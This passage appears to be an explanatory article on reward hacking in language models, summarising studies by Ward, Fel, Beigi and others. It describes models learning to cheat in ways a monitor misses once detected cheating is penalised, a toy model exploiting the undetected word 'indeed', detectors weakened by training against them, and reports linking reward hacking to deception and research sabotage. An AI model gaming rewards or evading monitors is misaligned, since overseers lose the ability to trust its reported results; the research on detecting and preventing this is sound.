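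Without a penalty, the model learned to cheat in this way in most of its attempts. A penalty eliminated the cheating that the monitor could detect, but in about 26% of attempts the model then cheated in a different way, which the monitor missed. Before this training, its overall cheating rate had been 4.7%. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference, because the undetected cheating was never penalized.

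In one toy task, a small model earned 1 point for answering a simple question, such as the colour of a banana, and 0.1 for each of four emphatic words, including "actually" and "indeed". The monitor could detect all of these words except "indeed". Training penalised the other three, but "A banana is indeed yellow" still earned 1.1 points, compared with 1 for the plain answer, and the model learned to use "indeed" consistently.

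Ward and colleagues propose changing which parts of the network learn from each attempt, while keeping the reward the same. They add two sets of artificial neurons to the model. Both sets normally learn from an attempt, but if the monitor flags it, only one of them does. After training, they delete that set. In the number puzzle, this reduced cheating of every kind to nearly zero. In a version of the task that made cheating impossible, the model also solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. When flagged attempts were treated like any others, deleting the extra neurons still left a cheating rate of about 22%.

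Ward and colleagues deliberately studied tasks where the monitor had a blind spot and penalties on detected cheating were inadequate, so their results don't mean that penalties usually fail. Osei's penalty, by contrast, covered both ways the cleaning robot could cheat. Ward and colleagues' own method also included a penalty in the toy tasks. But the number puzzle shows that a penalty can make a monitor's report look perfect while a quarter of the attempts still involve cheating.

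Other researchers look inside the model for signs of cheating. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the research company Goodfire used a detector that reads the activity of artificial neurons while a model processes text. The detector gives a score for an unwanted concept, such as reward hacking, and the training program subtracts a penalty based on the score:

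new reward = task reward − λ × penalty

λ sets the strength of the penalty, which can depend on the sum, average or highest of the scores in a response. Fel and colleagues report that the penalty suppressed reward hacking without reducing honest performance on the task, and that the effect extended to a second task.

A model can express a concept without relying on it. A program that screens job applications may recognise an applicant's gender, for example, but it shouldn't use it in its decision. Fel and colleagues applied a similar rule to sycophancy by penalising models for favouring a response *because* it agreed with the user, while leaving them able to recognise agreement. This reduced sycophancy in models with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters without changing the preference data.

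The two studies are compatible, because a penalty can work only on cheating that the detector catches. Ward and colleagues' monitor was designed to miss certain kinds of cheating, while an internal detector may respond to something common to different kinds. Even a good detector needs checking throughout training, because several studies have found that training a model against a detector can make the detector less reliable.

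A third approach tries to work out what a trained model has learned to favour. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's responses before and after training on human preferences, and estimates a reward that would explain the difference. It then breaks this reward into features and looks for those that contribute unusually strongly to known examples of reward hacking, such as long-winded answers and refusals of harmless requests. One remedy is to subtract these features from the reward and retrain the model. The paper reports much less reward hacking and a loss of ability of no more than 3%, but the method needs examples of the problem, so it may not help with one that nobody has noticed.

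### Cheating in current models

Reward hacking persists in the most capable models. Ward and colleagues cite developers' own reports of it in recent leading models and write that it has become more varied and sophisticated as models have improved. Dharna and colleagues conclude from their case studies that using large pre-trained models has not fixed the older failures and can make them worse.

The effects may also extend beyond the task a model learned to cheat on. Ward and colleagues cite research suggesting that reward hacking can lead to deception and sabotage of research, and Yang and colleagues describe similar findings. If this happens reliably, a flaw in the reward for one coding exercise could affect everything else the model does.

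Measuring how often a finished model cheats doesn't show which reward caused the cheating. DeepSeek trained R1 with rewards for accuracy, format, language, helpfulness and safety, and the model had also learned from human text. To find out whether one of these rewards caused a behavior, a developer would have to retrain the model without that reward, as DeepSeek did on a smaller scale for the language reward.
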